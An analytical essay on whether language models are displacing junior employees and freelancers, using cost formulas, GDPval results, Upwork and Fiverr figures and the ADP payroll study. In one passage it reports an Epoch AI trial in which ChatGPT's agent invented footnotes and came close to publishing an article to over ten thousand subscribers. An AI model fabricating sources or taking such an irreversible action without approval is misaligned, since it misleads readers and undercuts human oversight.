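Involving a junior also does little to protect the person in charge. In 2023, a Colorado lawyer filed invented cases. The lawyer discovered the problem before the hearing but said nothing, then falsely blamed a legal intern. The disciplinary judge suspended the lawyer for a year and a day, with all but 90 days on hold during probation.

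Firms may give some of the checking to juniors, since someone has to open every source and compare it with the draft. A beginner can confirm that a case exists or that a figure matches the ledger, but it takes more experience to notice that a real case doesn't support the argument or that a normal dose is wrong for a particular patient. Those errors do the most damage if missed.

Licensing rules require new doctors to work under supervision for years before they can practise alone, and in many countries trainee accountants and solicitors also need supervised experience to qualify. Hospitals will still need junior doctors to examine and treat patients in person. Accounting and law firms have no such need for trainees, and the rules don't require them to offer training places.

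## When does an imperfect model still replace a person?

Accounting and law firms don't need a flawless model to take on fewer trainees. Juniors make mistakes too, and seniors already spend part of their day finding them. An employer compares the cost of getting a usable result from a model with the cost of getting one from a junior. So a model whose drafts fail three times in ten can replace a junior, but one that lets through two serious errors in a hundred can be far too expensive.

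### The cost of one finished task

The cost of a finished task has four parts:

cost = D + K + r × R + u × L

- D is the cost of producing the first draft.
- K is the checking cost, meaning the time a competent person spends finding out whether the draft is right.
- r is the chance that the checker rejects the draft, and R is the cost of redoing it.
- u is the chance that an error gets past the checker, and L is the loss it causes.

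Both cases below are invented. In each, a junior who costs $40 an hour takes four hours to produce a draft, and a model run costs $5. A redo costs $180, of which $160 pays for another four hours of the junior's time and $20 pays for a senior's time to explain what went wrong.

The routine task is a summary of customer complaints for an internal meeting. A senior employee who costs $80 an hour takes half an hour to check each draft, and rejects 10% of the junior's drafts and 30% of the model's. A mistake that the senior employee misses costs almost nothing.

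The high-stakes task is a memo on how a client should pay tax on a property sale. The rejection rates are the same, but the reviewer costs $120 an hour and needs an hour and a half to check the junior's memo. Checking the model's memo takes three hours, because its errors are harder to predict and the reviewer opens every source. An error reaches the client in 0.5% of the junior's memos and 2% of the model's, and costs $50,000 each time.

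| | Routine, junior | Routine, model | High-stakes, junior | High-stakes, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | $160 | $5 | $160 | $5 |
| Checking | $40 | $40 | $180 | $360 |
| Redoing rejected drafts | $18 | $54 | $18 | $54 |
| Undetected errors | $0 | $0 | $250 | $1,000 |
| **Total** | **$218** | **$99** | **$608** | **$1,419** |

### What would flip the routine case

The model's drafts fail three times as often as the junior's, but its summary still costs less than half as much because its first drafts are nearly free. The $5 figure is realistic, since GPT-6 Astra cost $7.09 per task at maximum effort in coding tests that Artificial Analysis (2026) ran in September.

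The junior would be cheaper only if checking the model's draft cost $159, or about two hours of the senior's time, or if the model's run cost $124. Long agent runs can cost that much, since the Center for AI Safety allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 for each freelance project.

A model can save money even when the senior rejects most of its drafts. By the formula, the model stays cheaper until the senior rejects 96% of them. That threshold is too high, because the formula leaves out a second check on the redone work. If every failed draft goes to a junior at the full $218, trying the model first saves money as long as more than about one draft in five is usable ($45 ÷ $218). On Epoch AI's own tasks, where Hong found in November that no model met the standard for employees, trying the model first would add $45 to the cost of having a person do the work.

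Most of the saving is in junior hours. A summary takes an average of 4.4 junior hours when juniors write it, counting redone drafts, and 1.2 when the model writes it, because juniors redo only the three in ten that fail. If the firm needs no more summaries than before, three juniors can do the work of eleven. The firm would probably need somewhat more than three, since the drafts that fail are likely to be the harder ones, but the unreliable model would still replace most of the juniors who did the task.

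### What would flip the high-stakes case

Better first drafts would barely lower the cost of the model's tax memo, which would fall by only $54 if the reviewer never rejected a draft. Cheaper checking wouldn't be enough either, because the memo would still cost $1,059 if checking were free.

The result depends mainly on undetected errors. If they fell from 2% of the model's memos to just under 0.4%, the model would be cheaper than the junior even with a three-hour review. It would also be cheaper if the reviewer could check its memos as quickly as the junior's and missed errors no more often, since the cost would then be $489. A program that reliably compares each claim with its source might therefore do more to replace junior tax advisers than a model that writes a better memo.

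Employers can't easily measure how often errors go unnoticed. A firm can count rejected drafts from the first week, but it may learn how many errors it missed only from complaints and lawsuits years later. That alone makes caution about high-stakes work reasonable.

The check also has to happen before an error does harm. In a trial that Epoch AI published in February, Anson Ho had ChatGPT's agent copy an article into the newsletter's publishing program. The agent invented the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the publish button, which would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho was watching and could step in, but an agent that someone has to watch saves very little time.

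### GDPval's estimate of the savings

Patwardhan and colleagues did a similar calculation with measurements from 220 of GDPval's tasks. A professional took 404 minutes per task on average, worth $361 at the occupation's median wage. An expert took 109 minutes, worth $86, to assess a model's deliverable. Checking therefore cost about 24% as much as doing the work, close to the 25% in the invented routine case.

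GPT-5's run alone was 474 times cheaper than the professional. The saving shrinks enormously if an expert reviews the output and does the whole task whenever the model's version isn't good enough. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so the expected cost was

1 + 86 + 0.61 × 361 ≈ $307

which is 1.18 times cheaper than the professional working alone. The work also went 1.12 times faster. If the expert kept rerunning the model until it produced something satisfactory, it was 1.63 times cheaper. GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of the time, made the work about 11% more expensive.

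Newer models save more. With GPT-5.2 Pro's 60% win rate, the same review cost and an assumed $10 for the run, the work would be about 1.5 times cheaper. But even a model that won every comparison would be only about four times cheaper than the professional, because reviewing its work would still cost $86. Further savings would require checking faster or checking less.

The estimate understates the savings from using the model in two ways. First, Patwardhan and colleagues assume that a professional completely redoes every task the model loses. When other experts rated the deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost, they called only about 29% bad or catastrophic. They considered most of the others usable, and some better than the professional's. If an employer redid only that 29%, or about 18% of all tasks, the work would be about 2.4 times cheaper. Second, the estimate includes the cost of reviewing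 the model's work but not the professional's, which a supervisor would often read too.

The estimate also favors the model because it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3% of GPT-5's losses, or 1.8% of all its deliverables. If the reviewer misses one in ten of these mistakes and each missed mistake costs $50,000, the average cost is about $90 per task, more than the $54 the model saves.

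Reviewing a draft with many small faults can also take more work than it saves. Ho had Claude Opus 4.5 write a newsletter article and gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The model added the missing graphs and links but introduced new errors. Ho decided that rewriting the article from scratch would be easier, so the review and revision had saved him no work.

### Twenty steps at 95%

A common argument against agents is that their errors compound. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result, it gets all 20 right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). On this view, agents will be unreliable at long tasks until they almost never make a mistake.

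The calculation assumes that nothing catches an error before the end. Suppose a check after each step finds four out of five errors and the agent corrects them. Each step then fails 1% of the time, and all 20 succeed 82% of the time, even though the agent is no more accurate than before.

The check has to be independent, meaning it doesn't fail for the same reason as the agent. Comparing an invoice total with the bank's record is a good check, and so was Bun's existing test suite, but an agent rereading its own work is a poor one. A junior analyst's recommendation has no independent checks at each step, so the pessimistic figure may be more accurate for that task.

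### Sudden jumps or gradual gains

If errors compound, models should do far worse on long tasks than on short ones. With each improvement, workers should then see models go quite suddenly from nearly always failing at a new range of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) call this pattern a crashing wave and contrast it with a rising tide, in which models gradually get better at tasks of every length.

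The MIT FutureTech team began with the O\*NET catalogue and kept tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They collected about 12,000 examples covering more than 6,000 of these tasks, and had five of 41 models answer each example. People with experience of the work then gave over 60,000 ratings from 1 to 9, judging how a manager would see the answer. A score of 7 or more means the manager could use the answer without edits, 4 to 6 means it needs editing, and anything lower means it needs substantial or complete rework.

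Across all models, 60% of answers were usable without edits. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The share of usable answers was 64% in office and administrative support, 56% in computing and mathematics, and 50% in law.

Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in task length lowered models' success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. If errors compounded with each added step, a model that succeeds on 60% of 90-minute tasks would succeed on less than 1% of 15-hour tasks with ten times as many steps (0.6¹⁰). Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to over 70%, with similar gains on shorter and longer tasks.

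This is good evidence against sudden jumps in written work, but it doesn't cover everything a junior does. Each example contained all the information the model needed, and models had to answer in 700 words or fewer, without opening files, using software or talking to anyone. A task that takes a person 15 hours and ends in 700 words is probably mostly research, and a rater who sees only the answer may not be able to tell whether the research was sound. On GDPval, where models produce whole files, their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. In METR's tests of programming and research, success falls about four times as steeply with task length as in the MIT data. Mertens and colleagues think this may be because METR's tasks more often have a single right answer.

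For routine work, though, gradual gains may already have made models good enough to replace juniors. In the invented summary example, a model with a 70% success rate cost $99, against $218 for the junior. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 if progress continues at the same pace, which they regard as the fast end of what is plausible. At 95%, the summary would cost $54, saving the employer another $45, but the employer already had good reason to switch at 70%.

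An imperfect model is less likely to replace a person in work that needs high reliability. During the study period, the best models were likely to succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that took a person up to about five minutes.

The team also tested models that were given the information they needed, but a company has to pay to connect a model to its records. In the routine case the model saves $119 per summary, so a firm that spends $20,000 on the connection needs about 170 summaries to earn it back. A large call centre might produce that many in a week. A small firm that writes one a month would need 14 years, so its junior keeps the task even though the model costs less per summary.

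### The O-ring argument

The calculations so far treat each task separately, but tasks in a job often depend on each other. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer described production as a chain in which one failed step ruins the whole product. He named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor, who later applied the model to automation. He argued that when a machine makes some steps more reliable or cheaper, the steps people still do become more valuable.

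*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds that workers have limited time, so automating one task lets them concentrate on the others. In an invented example, an analyst spends a day on a report and a client meeting, and the client pays $1,000 times the quality of the report times the quality of the meeting, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With half a day for each, the analyst reaches 0.6 on both, and the client pays $360. If a model writes the report, also at 0.6, the analyst spends the whole day on the meeting and reaches 0.9, and the client pays $540.

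The model is no better at reports than the analyst, but using it makes the day worth 50% more. A worse model would also help, as long as its quality was above 0.4. At 0.5, for example, the client would pay $450. So an imperfect model can be worth using even when nobody corrects its output.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise when a firm automates part of their job. They also argue that exposure scores overstate displacement because they average over tasks as if the tasks were independent. Ho similarly expects that if Claude becomes better than Epoch AI's staff at preparing podcast questions, the staff will spend their time asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

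The argument for keeping a worker holds only while some important task still needs a person. Suppose the analyst costs $320 a day, which leaves the firm $220 of the $540. If the model also ran the meeting, the firm would pay almost nothing and keep $600 times the quality of the model's meetings. At a quality of 0.3 this is $180, so the firm keeps the analyst. At 0.4 it is $240, so the firm replaces the analyst, although the client gets a much worse meeting.

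The model's meetings improved only slightly, but the firm went from needing an analyst all day to not needing one. Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that firms automate in discrete steps, sometimes several tasks at once, even when machines improve smoothly. The gradual progress in the MIT data should therefore not reassure juniors, because models can improve slowly for years without changing a particular job, and the firm can then cut that job in one budget round.

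*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar result by considering the order of the steps in a job. When a model hands its work to a person partway through, the person has the extra work of reading and checking it. A firm may therefore automate a step that falls between two automated ones, such as a junior's invoice matching, even when the junior does it better than the model.

### Learning from repeated work

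A junior's work costs less with practice. If the senior rejects 30% of a new junior's summaries and 10% after six months, the cost per summary drops from $254 to $218. The senior also learns which mistakes this person tends to make and can check faster. Models had no comparable advantage until recently.

In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported an experiment with *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based game that models are unlikely to have memorised. The models played a part of the game that has 21 objectives and takes an experienced player two to four hours. They played it up to 30 times, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of the games would count. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better at the end than at the start, and stayed far below an experienced player's 20 objectives. They tried few different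 decks and kept taking avoidable damage. Even a guide with an expert's advice helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives.

Models have since become much better at learning on the job. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares models that play eight practice games before two scored games with models that play only the scored games. In one version of the test, practice raised Claude Opus 5.5's score by five objectives and other leading models' scores by two or three. Ou writes in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans on EBR-bench* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games. The best models can now learn on the job, though it was fair to say in the summer of 2026 that models couldn't.

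The comparison with people rests on only 13 players. Ten games take an experienced player 20 to 40 hours, about a week of work, while a junior employee keeps learning for years from feedback much vaguer than a game's list of objectives. The models also learn only through their notes and summaries of earlier play. An outside audit in July found that these notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes, though Epoch AI says stronger models now take better notes.

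For an employer, notes have an advantage over experience. A firm can give one agent's notes on its house style to every other agent the same day, whereas a junior who leaves takes most of what they have learned with them. Practice would help less with the tax memo, because when an error gets past the reviewer, nobody corrects it, and neither a junior nor a model can learn from it.

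## What has happened to demand for freelancers?

Employers pay juniors partly to learn the job, but a client on a freelance platform usually wants one finished piece of work. Someone who needs a product description can buy it on Upwork or Fiverr, two of the largest marketplaces for such work, or spend ten minutes trying a model. If the model's version is good enough, the client doesn't post the job.

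Freelance platforms tend to show displacement early because the hiring client has no employment contract to end and no other duties to reassign. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* contrasts this with ordinary jobs, which bundle many kinds of task under contracts that are slow to change. Platforms also record each posting, contract and payment by date, whereas payroll data show only who has a job and what they earn.

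Many freelancers have years of experience, unlike junior employees, but much of the work clients buy from them is short, clearly described and easy to check, like the work offices give beginners.

### Comparing writers with video editors

Economists measure ChatGPT's effect on demand for freelancers with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in demand for work that AI can do with the change in demand for work that it can't. Comparing the number of writing jobs before and after ChatGPT isn't enough, because demand also rises and falls for other reasons, such as the end of the pandemic boom in remote work.

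Suppose clients posted 1,000 writing jobs a month before ChatGPT and 700 afterwards, while video editing jobs, which ChatGPT affected little, fell from 1,000 to 900. Writing jobs fell by 30% and video editing jobs by 10%, so the method attributes the difference of 20 percentage points to ChatGPT.

This comparison works only if demand for the two kinds of work would have moved together without AI, and if AI didn't affect the comparison group. The gap overstates the loss of writing jobs if clients use their savings on writing to buy more videos, and understates it if AI also takes some of the video work. Timing is a particular problem for programming, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when technology companies were cutting costs for other reasons.

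### The first losses, in 2022 and 2023

The largest early study, *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024), covered 1.4 million postings on a major global platform from July 2021 to July 2023. It found that postings for writing and coding fell by 21%, relative to more manual work, within eight months of ChatGPT's release. The Decoder reported that writing fell most, by about 30%, while software and web development fell by about 21%. Postings for image work fell by 17% after image generators came out.

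Demirci and colleagues found that the clients who kept posting asked for more complex work and offered higher pay. But there were fewer postings and more competition for each one, so freelancers weren't necessarily better off.

Many job postings never lead to a hire. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) instead tracks individual freelancers on Upwork. In the occupations most affected by ChatGPT, such as copyediting, freelancers got about 2% fewer contracts a month and earned about 5% less than those in less affected occupations. Designers also lost work and income after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out.

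Postings thus fell much more steeply than contracts at first. The studies use different samples, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but clients may also have stopped posting the jobs they were least likely to fill. The 21% refers to postings, not to the share of freelancers who lost their work.

### Which skills lost and which gained

Demand can rise for some skills and fall for others within the same broad category of work. In *Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (2025), Teutloff and colleagues divided a platform's postings into 116 narrow groups of skills and had a language model judge whether AI could replace each skill, make it more useful, or barely affect it. Demand for replaceable skills, such as writing and translation, was 20% to 50% below its expected trend. Demand fell most for short jobs, as *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) also notes.

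Total demand on the platform still rose because clients posted more work of the other two kinds. Demand for machine learning programming grew by 24%, and demand for building chatbots nearly tripled. But a translator can't become a machine learning programmer in a few weeks, so the growth did little to help many of those who had lost work.

In *AI and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong offer a theory of why language models help some freelancers and hurt others. While models are still weak at an occupation's tasks, each improvement makes its workers more productive, and they gain. Past an "inflection point", each improvement lets clients do without them. The paper argues that models had passed this point in translation when ChatGPT came out, but not in web development. Consistent with this, translators on a large platform got fewer jobs and earned less, while web developers got more jobs and earned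 more.

Web developers' gains and the fall in coding postings that Demirci and colleagues found could both be true, because the studies measure different things. A developer who works faster can accept more jobs even if clients post fewer. But those gains came from a model that could write snippets of code but couldn't finish and test a feature on its own, so web developers' position may have changed since.

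### Did a good record protect freelancers?

*Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, a summary of Hui and colleagues' study from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports that freelancers with higher past earnings lost more. For each 1% of additional past earnings, they lost a further 0.5% of jobs and 1.7% of monthly income. The study found no sign that clients stopped hiring mediocre writers first and kept the best. At the reported rate, someone who had earned 10% more would have lost an extra 17% of their income. That is hard to reconcile with an average loss of about 5%, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

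A possible explanation is that clients have less reason to pay extra for the best writers when a model can draft the text. If a client used to choose between a poor text for $30 and a good one for $150, and a model now writes a fairly good one for almost nothing, the $150 writer stands to lose more than the $30 writer.

The pattern reverses in work that AI makes more useful. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for novices generally fell even there, so clients who wanted a chatbot built were looking for someone who already knew how. A strong record therefore gives some help to freelancers whose skills clients still need, but it doesn't protect those whose work a model can do.

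Freelancers in more exposed fields have bid for work outside their old field and for more valuable contracts, according to research by Yiu and colleagues cited in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026). Specialised skills limited how far they could move. Programmers have had more freedom to branch out. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT let them take on a wider range of programming tasks, though this also meant that more of them competed for the same jobs.

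*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) is based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, of whom 21 used AI in their work and 16 thought it replaced work like theirs. Freelancers who refuse to use AI fall behind rivals who use it, but using it doesn't bring back clients who now use AI themselves.

### Postings on Upwork in 2026

Chin and colleagues provide the most recent detailed figures. They work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit from the message that AI and freelancers work well together, but their data are better than outsiders can usually get. They calculated each category's share of all Upwork postings in the first halves of 2025 and 2026.

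| Category | Share in early 2025 | Share in early 2026 | Change in the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.8% | 1.3% | −31% |
| Data entry and transcription | 1.4% | 1.1% | −22% |
| Art and illustration | 1.2% | 1.1% | −11% |
| Virtual assistance | 3.4% | 3.2% | −6% |
| Accounting and bookkeeping | 4.0% | 3.8% | −4% |
| Graphic and presentation design | 10.6% | 10.5% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 8.6% | 10.0% | +16% |
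| Mobile app development | 5.5% | 7.8% | +41% |

Demand for content writers is still falling more than three years after ChatGPT's release, so the early losses weren't just the result of clients experimenting. Demand for data entry, which economists once used as a comparison for writing because they thought it was relatively safe from AI, is now falling too. Illustration fell much faster than graphic design, perhaps because clients can use a generated picture as it is but still need designers for editable files and matching sets. Demand for video and animation grew. On the Remote Labor Index, where such projects are common, even the best model failed more than four in five projects.

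The coding data are harder to interpret. Web development's share of all postings fell by two percentage points in the same year, and mobile development's share rose by slightly more. Some clients may have asked for an app instead of a website. The fall also fits Qiao and colleagues' theory, if models have now passed the inflection point in web development, but a change in shares can't show which explanation is right.

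The table shows shares, not numbers of jobs, so a category can gain share while it shrinks. Chin and colleagues report that Upwork postings fell overall between early 2023 and early 2025, and that content-writing postings fell more than twice as fast.

They also compared postings with ChatGPT conversations in 63 categories. Categories with heavy ChatGPT use relative to past hiring mostly lost share on Upwork, and the others mostly gained. This pattern holds for 43 of the 63. Fourteen of the exceptions lost share even though people used ChatGPT relatively little for them, so something other than ChatGPT must have contributed to those losses.

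### Larger jobs at about the same hourly rate

Clients have also begun to post jobs that involve AI, such as connecting a model to a company's software or correcting a model's output. Fixed budgets for these jobs are about 52% larger than for other postings in the same category and month. Chin and colleagues found that the hourly rates clients offer for such work are only about 1.5% higher. Freelancers hired by the hour work about 41% more hours in the first 90 days, so the extra money mostly pays for extra work.

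A fall in postings could therefore be harmless if clients were combining several small jobs into one large one. The two companies' results suggest that clients have done this, but that it has not made up for the losses.

Fiverr reported in October that its number of active buyers had fallen by 25.8% over a year, while the average buyer spent 12.9% more (Edgeman, 2026, *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*). Total spending therefore fell by about 16% (0.742 × 1.129 = 0.838). Projects worth $1,000 or more grew to 16% of the value of completed work, led by programming and graphics and design. By contrast, writing and translation had fallen by more than 24% in the second quarter, according to Webull, a share-trading company.

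Upwork has held up better. In its third-quarter results, Upwork (2026) reported that clients spent $914 million, that the average client spent 8% more than a year before, and that the average contract was the largest ever. Spending on freelancers with AI skills rose by 55% to $112 million, about 12% of the total. But the company's revenue fell by about 8%, from $201.7 million in the same quarter of 2025 to $186 million.

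These are all the companies' own statements to investors, who like to hear about a shift to larger projects, but neither company had any reason to exaggerate its losses. Fiverr's chief executive, Micha Kaufman, said in July that AI was absorbing "high-volume, low-value, transactional tasks" (Globes, *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites*, 2026), and the company cut its revenue forecast for the year by about a tenth.

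### Agents that work with freelancers

In November 2025 Upwork published its own research on whether agents could do its freelancers' jobs. It gave Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than 300 real jobs from its platform, all simple, clearly described and priced below $500. Experienced freelancers graded the results and commented on the failures so that the agents could try again.

The comments raised Claude's completion rate on data science jobs from 64% to 93%, and Gemini's on sales and marketing jobs from 17% to 31%. Each round of comments took an expert about 20 minutes. Upwork presented this as evidence that agents need human partners, but a client could equally conclude that they now need to pay a freelancer for only 20 minutes on a job that used to take several hours. Upwork earns its money by supplying those experts, and it didn't test whether the client could have written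 the comments. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones presumably need fewer comments.

Since August, AI agents have been able to search for freelancers and draft job postings on Upwork by themselves. In November the company announced Upwork Now, which lets clients and agents reach freelancers who are online and can start immediately. Upwork says that spending on work started through the agent connection more than doubled in October, but it gives no amount, so the starting figure may have been tiny.

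### Where the missing work went

A job that disappears from a platform hasn't necessarily gone to a model. A client who likes a freelancer may hire them directly next time to avoid the platform's fee. Other clients may never reach the platform. Kaufman told investors in October that "It is not a talent problem. It is a funnel problem", because people now ask AI assistants instead of searching the web, so fewer come across Fiverr. This and the cause he gave in July probably both matter, but only the July one means that a model did the work.

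*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) tracks spending more directly. It uses payments that US firms made through an expense-management company between 2021 and 2025, which show how much each firm spent on AI companies and on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr. The firms that had relied most on freelancers before ChatGPT's release adopted AI earlier and cut their marketplace spending more. Among these firms, each dollar cut from marketplace spending was accompanied by about three cents more spending on AI.

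This is the best evidence that the same firms are replacing freelancers with AI, but it doesn't prove that three cents spent on AI buys the same work as a dollar spent on freelancers. Some firms may have dropped the work, hired the freelancer directly, or had their own staff do it with a model. The data also end in 2025, so they don't cover the agents that can now finish long tasks.

The early studies were done when ChatGPT could draft a blog post but not open a spreadsheet, so their estimates are a poor guide to what today's models displace. They may also not apply to ordinary employment. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that online platforms cover a small part of the labour market and mostly leave out work in teams. A firm that stops buying product descriptions on Fiverr may keep its marketing assistant, who now writes them with a model.

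## Has AI reduced hiring of junior employees?

If language models displace junior employees, the first sign will probably be that companies stop advertising some junior jobs. They don't announce these decisions, so economists look for evidence of them in payrolls, household surveys, job advertisements and unemployment claims.

American employers have cut back on hiring people in their early twenties in the occupations most exposed to AI. AI is probably part of the reason, at least since 2024. But the slowdown began before ChatGPT came out, and higher interest rates, remote work and the end of a hiring boom affected many of the same occupations, so nobody can yet say how much of the slowdown AI caused.

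### The ADP payrolls

Much of the debate concerns *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which three Stanford economists published in August 2025 and revised a year later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. They keep only firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026, because a large firm that switched to ADP would otherwise look like a burst of hiring. This leaves between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They sort these employees by age and divide their occupations into five groups by exposure score.

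They found no sign that AI has destroyed jobs across the economy. Total employment in these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The picture is different for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who worked in the more exposed occupations in 2022, there were 89 in June 2026, but there would have been 110 if those occupations had kept pace with the rest. The shortfall is

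1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

or 19%. That doesn't mean AI took 19% of these jobs. Almost half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, such as home health aide, which may have nothing to do with AI. If employment there had stood still, the shortfall would be 11%.

Employment of young workers fell 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew 10% in the rest. The more exposed occupations employed about 57% of young workers at the start, so their total employment fell by only about 2% (0.57 × −11% + 0.43 × 10%), while every older age group's total employment grew.

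Employment of older workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups of occupations. This is evidence against a general slump in software or customer service, which should have hurt experienced staff too.

The gap has also widened, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. (Earlier versions of the study led with 13% and 16%, but those figures came from a statistical model that compared workers within the same firm, so they don't form one series with the 19%.)

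### Fewer hires, not more departures

The gap comes from slower hiring, not dismissals. Since 2022, people have left jobs of every kind less often, and for young workers the drop was no smaller in occupations highly exposed to AI than in the least exposed ones. Hiring also slowed everywhere, but it slowed more for young people in exposed occupations, so graduates looking for a first job have fewer openings to apply for.

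Base salaries followed similar paths in occupations more and less exposed to AI at every age, and young recruits' starting pay had no clear link with exposure. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) notes that AI should in principle affect wages as well as jobs. But pay is often slow to adjust, and ADP's salary figures leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in well-paid exposed jobs.

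### Where people hand tasks over to Claude

If AI is responsible, junior employment should have fallen most where people use models to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's labels for Claude conversations. For each occupation, they measured how much people use Claude, how much of that use is automating and how much is complementary, and included all three measures in one regression. The right-hand column shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in automating use.

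| Age | Most exposed fifth compared with least exposed (points) | Per standard deviation of automating use (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.8 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 (could be chance) | −3.6 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 (could be chance) | −1.7 (could be chance) |
| 35–40 | +0.1 (could be chance) | −1.4 (could be chance) |
| 41–49 | +3.1 (could be chance) | −0.8 (could be chance) |
| 50 and over | −0.9 (could be chance) | −0.6 (could be chance) |

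Using AI to automate work is strongly linked to job losses among the youngest workers, and the link weakens steadily with age. Using AI to complement work was not linked to job losses, and among people in their forties it was associated with slightly faster employment growth. The pattern for young workers also holds in Anthropic's later data.

The study's best evidence for an effect of AI in particular is that juniors were hurt mainly in the occupations where people hand tasks over to Claude. It is hard to see why higher interest rates would produce that pattern. But this is still a correlation across occupations, and work that is easy to hand to a model may also be easy to standardise, merge or send abroad.

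Brynjolfsson and colleagues also scored occupations on how much they rely on codified and tacit knowledge. They measured codified knowledge by the formal education an occupation requires and by activities such as analysing data. They measured tacit knowledge by the experience and on-the-job training it requires and by activities such as coaching others. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge.

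The result for codified knowledge disappears among occupations with similar shares of college graduates, because schooling is a large part of how the economists measured codified knowledge. The result for tacit knowledge still holds in that comparison.

### Rival explanations in numbers

Occupations that score high on exposure differ from the others in many ways, such as employing more graduates and letting more people work from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison while holding some of these differences constant. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25 in firms that have been in the data since January 2018, so it starts from 17.9 percentage points rather than 19%.

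| Held constant | Gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | 17.3 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 (borderline) |
| Interest rates, remote work advertisements and degrees together | 8.0 (could be chance) |

Controlling for education cuts the gap in half, from 17.9 to 9.1, and no other single factor makes a large difference. If AI is best at what people learn in college, a high share of graduates is partly a sign of exposure to AI, and controlling for it removes some of AI's effect. But if something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, 9.1 is closer to the truth.

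Education can't fully explain the gap, because the gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree. In those occupations, employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, and workers up to age 30 were affected. Exposed jobs that can't be done from home include bank teller, file clerk and receptionist.

The last figure, 8.0, is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a shortfall of about 19 points to a surplus of about 3, so it is compatible with both no effect and the full 17.9-point shortfall. With all the controls included, there is too little data to separate the effect of AI from the effects of other factors that accompany it.

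### Was the decline under way before ChatGPT?

The most serious objection is that workers in the occupational groups most exposed to AI became more likely to claim unemployment insurance from early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and that this risk levelled off afterwards. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk for each broad occupational group from monthly records of claims in each US state.

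Unemployment claims are a poor measure of how graduates are faring because they miss most people who have never had a job, so Frank and colleagues also looked at 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated in 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to get the jobs most exposed to AI in their first months on the job market, and this too began before ChatGPT. They were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests a weak market for graduates more than an effect of AI.

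Some of their own results fit the AI explanation better. Before December 2022, graduates whose first job was in a more exposed occupation earned a premium, which has since shrunk by about 70%. Yet graduates whose courses covered more of the skills that models have, such as writing and coding, found jobs slightly faster after ChatGPT than other graduates. The effects are small, and the most recent course descriptions date from 2017.

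Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that employment in the exposed occupations was already following a different trend. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and the middle of 2020, because office work held up better in the pandemic. That gain was gone by November 2022. If the decline were only the end of a boom, it should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years and left relative employment about 17 points below its pre-pandemic level.

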